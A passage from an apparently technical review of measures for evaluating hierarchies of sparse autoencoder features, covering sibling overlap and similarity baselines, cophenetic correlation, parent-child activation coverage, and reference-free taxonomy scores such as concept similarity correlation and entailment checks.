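| Nested sparsity | 0.320 | 0.214 |
| H-SAE | 0.000 | 0.021 |

Nested sparsity has by far the most overlap between siblings. On CLIP, about 1,700 of its features, half of the graph, have an index above 0.5 with their closest sibling. On DINOv2, about 700 do, roughly a third. On CLIP, the index with the closest sibling averages 0.07 at the top level and 0.46 to 0.49 at the next three levels.

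Some of these siblings may be distinct concepts that often appear together, such as hens and roosters, so the figures don't prove that half the features are redundant. But this SAE also has the deepest graph and the highest sibling similarity, and duplicates could account for part of both. The simplest control is to merge siblings whose Jaccard index exceeds a fixed threshold, rebuild the graph, and report its depth and scores alongside the originals.

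Monosemanticity, abstractness and sibling similarity also depend on how the encoder spreads out its vectors. The average similarity between two images is about 0.01 in DINOv2, while CLIP's vectors are much closer together. Grandien and colleagues therefore report the average similarity between features of each SAE as a baseline for sibling similarity. For the TopK SAE, it is 0.61 on CLIP, 0.03 on DINOv2 and 0.64 on Gemma. For the H-SAE on CLIP, it is 0.85, so a group of CLIP features with a sibling similarity of 0.80 would be below the baseline for the H-SAE but well above it for the TopK SAE. Raw scores aren't comparable across encoders, or even across SAEs on the same encoder.

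Even after subtracting a baseline, these measures score an encoder's groupings with that encoder's own vectors. If CLIP places swimming pools near billiard tables because of the word "pool", a measure based on CLIP's vectors will score them as similar. That is acceptable for studying what CLIP encodes. To check whether the groups would make sense to someone else, the evaluator can compute the same measures with vectors from a different encoder, such as DINOv2 for a graph built from CLIP.

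### Cophenetic correlation

Sibling similarity considers one group at a time. Cophenetic correlation, an older measure from hierarchical clustering, tests whether distances across the whole tree match distances in the data. For two data points i and j, let x(i, j) be their dissimilarity and t(i, j) the height at which the clustering first merges them. The measure is the ordinary correlation between the two over all pairs:

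c = Σ (x(i, j) − x̄)(t(i, j) − t̄) / √[ Σ (x(i, j) − x̄)² × Σ (t(i, j) − t̄)² ]

A feature graph has no merge heights, so Grandien and colleagues replace t with the depth of the lowest common ancestor of two leaves. They replace x with the similarity between the leaves' average vectors, as in sibling similarity. An artificial root above all the components ensures that every pair has a common ancestor. The results for CLIP are:

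| SAE type | Leaves | Cophenetic correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 1,884 | 0.187 |
| EWG-SAE | 808 | 0.022 |
| Nested dictionaries | 922 | 0.220 |
| Nested sparsity | 1,971 | 0.252 |
| H-SAE | 5,776 | 0.077 |

In a two-level graph, the common ancestor is either a shared parent or the artificial root. The measure therefore tests only whether siblings are more alike than other pairs, which is nearly what sibling similarity tests. Grandien and colleagues find the two measures consistent, with nested sparsity scoring highest and the EWG-SAE and H-SAE scoring close to random.

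The low value for the H-SAE is partly a matter of arithmetic. With two levels, the correlation equals

c = g × √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of leaf pairs that are siblings and g is the gap in average similarity between siblings and other pairs, in standard deviations. Each H-SAE parent has 16 children, so only 0.26% of the pairs are siblings, and the square root is 0.051. A correlation of 0.077 therefore means a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. If 3% of the pairs were siblings, the same gap would give a correlation of 0.26, higher than any value in the table.

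So the H-SAE's siblings are more alike than its other features, although the absolute difference may be small because all its features are so similar. More generally, cophenetic correlation can't rank SAEs whose groups differ greatly in size. Reporting the absolute difference would avoid this problem for two-level graphs.

### Predicting parents from their children

Luo and colleagues use a smaller set of measures for their HSAE, the forest of features from four linked SAEs. They predict that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is, then count the parents for which this prediction is wrong. This count is the Hamming distance between the predicted and actual activity, and lower is better. They also compute how often a parent is active when its child is, called activation coverage, and how often a child is active when its parent is.

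The baseline is four SAEs trained separately and then linked by the same similarity rule. In the table, the HSAE's value comes before the baseline's. All the SAEs have about 50 active features at each level.

| Network and layer | Parent active, given child | Child active, given parent | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.40 / 0.33 | 23.2 / 34.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.34 | 21.3 / 36.1 |
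| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.40 | 19.4 / 30.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 28.7 / 46.4 |

The HSAE does better in every row, but its coverage is still low. On Qwen3 4B, one of Alibaba's smaller language models, the parent is inactive in about two thirds of the cases where a child is active. Even on Gemma, average coverage is well below the 0.9 that Grandien and colleagues require of every link. Luo and colleagues built the links from the similarity of encoder vectors, so their coverage figures aren't circular, as they would be if the links had been chosen for coverage, though the training still favours high coverage.

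The Hamming distance grows with the number of active features. At layer 13 of Gemma, the HSAE's distance rises from 21.3 to 46.3 when the number of active features doubles, while the baseline's rises from 36.1 to 78.9. The HSAE makes about 59% as many errors as the baseline in both cases, so the ratio is more useful than either distance.

The average probability that a child is active given its parent depends on how many children the parent has. If a parent has eight children that never fire together, the average can't exceed 1/8, even when the hierarchy is perfect. Refinement frequency doesn't have this limit because it requires only at least one active child. Duplicated children would raise the average, but Luo and colleagues report that siblings in the HSAE don't fire together more often than in the baseline.

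Removing parts of the method shows how closely these measures follow its training. Without the loss term that pulls parents towards their children, the Hamming distance rises from 21.3 to 29.7. Forcing every feature to have a parent raises it to 24.0, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that some features don't belong in a tree. They may be right, but leaving out the 20% of features with the weakest matches would probably lower the distance even if the remaining links were no better.

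For a more independent assessment, Luo and colleagues sampled 5,000 linked pairs and showed Qwen3-Max, a larger Alibaba model, 15 text excerpts for each feature, with the active words marked. It accepted significantly more pairs from the HSAE than from the baseline. They asked it only whether one of the two concepts was a more specific version of the other, so a link that pointed the wrong way would still count as valid. The HSAE also had less absorption in the spelling test, which its training doesn't target. At the largest size, the HSAE scored 0.92 and the baseline 0.84, where 1 means no absorption.

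### Measures that compare meanings

All the measures so far rely on activations. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2025) scores hierarchies of words using only the concepts' names or descriptions. An evaluator could name SAE features and then apply the same measures to them, but a bad name could make a good link look wrong.

Their concept similarity correlation (CSC) is close to cophenetic correlation but covers all concepts, not only leaves. For every pair of concepts, it compares the similarity of their descriptions, according to a language model's embeddings, with their Wu–Palmer similarity in the taxonomy:

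W(a, b) = 2 × depth of the lowest common ancestor / (depth of a + depth of b)

The root has depth 1. In a small taxonomy with bird and dog under animal, and rooster and owl under bird, rooster and owl have a similarity of 2 × 2/(3 + 3) = 0.67, while rooster and dog have a similarity of 2 × 1/(3 + 2) = 0.40. CSC is Kendall's rank correlation between similarity in the taxonomy and similarity in meaning, so it is high when concepts with similar meanings are close together in the taxonomy.

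A high CSC doesn't guarantee that the parents are more general than their children, so Wullschleger and colleagues add an entailment check. They ask a language model whether the child's description implies a sentence such as "antipasto is a type of appetizer". The strict version uses the probability that the sentence follows, and the lenient version uses the probability that the description doesn't contradict it.

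One way to score a hierarchy without a reference is to take the geometric mean of the link probabilities along each path from the root, then average over all concepts. If animal → bird has a probability of 0.9 and bird → rooster has 0.4, rooster's path scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.60. A false link near the root lowers the score of every concept below it, so it reduces the average more than a misplaced leaf does.

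Wullschleger and colleagues then tested whether these scores track F1 against real references. Neither Grandien and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues did this for their measures. Wullschleger and colleagues took five taxonomies of food, medicine and verbs, with 941 to 13,936 concepts each, and damaged them in steps, moving between 2% and 32% of the concepts to random new parents. For each damaged version, they computed F1 against the original and compared it with the reference-free scores.

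CSC and the strict entailment check correlated strongly with F1 on all five taxonomies. The lenient entailment check did worse, probably because the language model often doesn't label a false link a contradiction. An older measure that only checks whether leaves resemble their siblings worked well on most taxonomies when leaves could move, but it didn't change when only inner concepts moved. Sibling similarity should do somewhat better because it includes groups of inner concepts, but it would still miss a coherent group attached to the wrong parent.

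Random moves produce obvious errors, such as bread under beverages. In a harder test, Wullschleger and colleagues moved concepts only to one of the 100 nearest alternatives. The entailment checks still tracked F1 well, but CSC tracked it less closely because a short move barely changes the taxonomy's overall shape. Discovery methods often make local mistakes like these, so the entailment checks are probably more useful than CSC for finding them.

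Entailment scores aren't reliable enough to judge individual links, though. When Wullschleger and colleagues mixed true links with equal numbers of random pairs, the strict check found 65% of the true links in one food taxonomy, and 79% of the links it accepted were true. For medical terms, it found only 50% of the true links. For verbs, 56% of the links it accepted were true, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Replacing words with synonyms also changed the entailment scores more than it changed CSC.

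The test also has to match the type of link in the hierarchy. An entailment check should reject field → cow, but it should also reject tennis → tennis racket, which Grandien and colleagues count as valid. To fit their wider definition, the test sentence would have to allow for parts and associated objects.

The scores are useful only for comparison. In a small example by Wullschleger and colleagues, the correct taxonomy had a CSC of 0.45 and a strict entailment score of 0.56, although the product of the two was the highest among 10,000 sampled arrangements. They also don't expect scores to be comparable between taxonomies with different concepts. This limits comparisons between SAEs, because each SAE learns its own features. It is safer to hold one SAE's features and their names fixed and compare different ways of linking them, such as activation coverage with a threshold of 0.75 or 0.9 and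 a rule based on feature directions.
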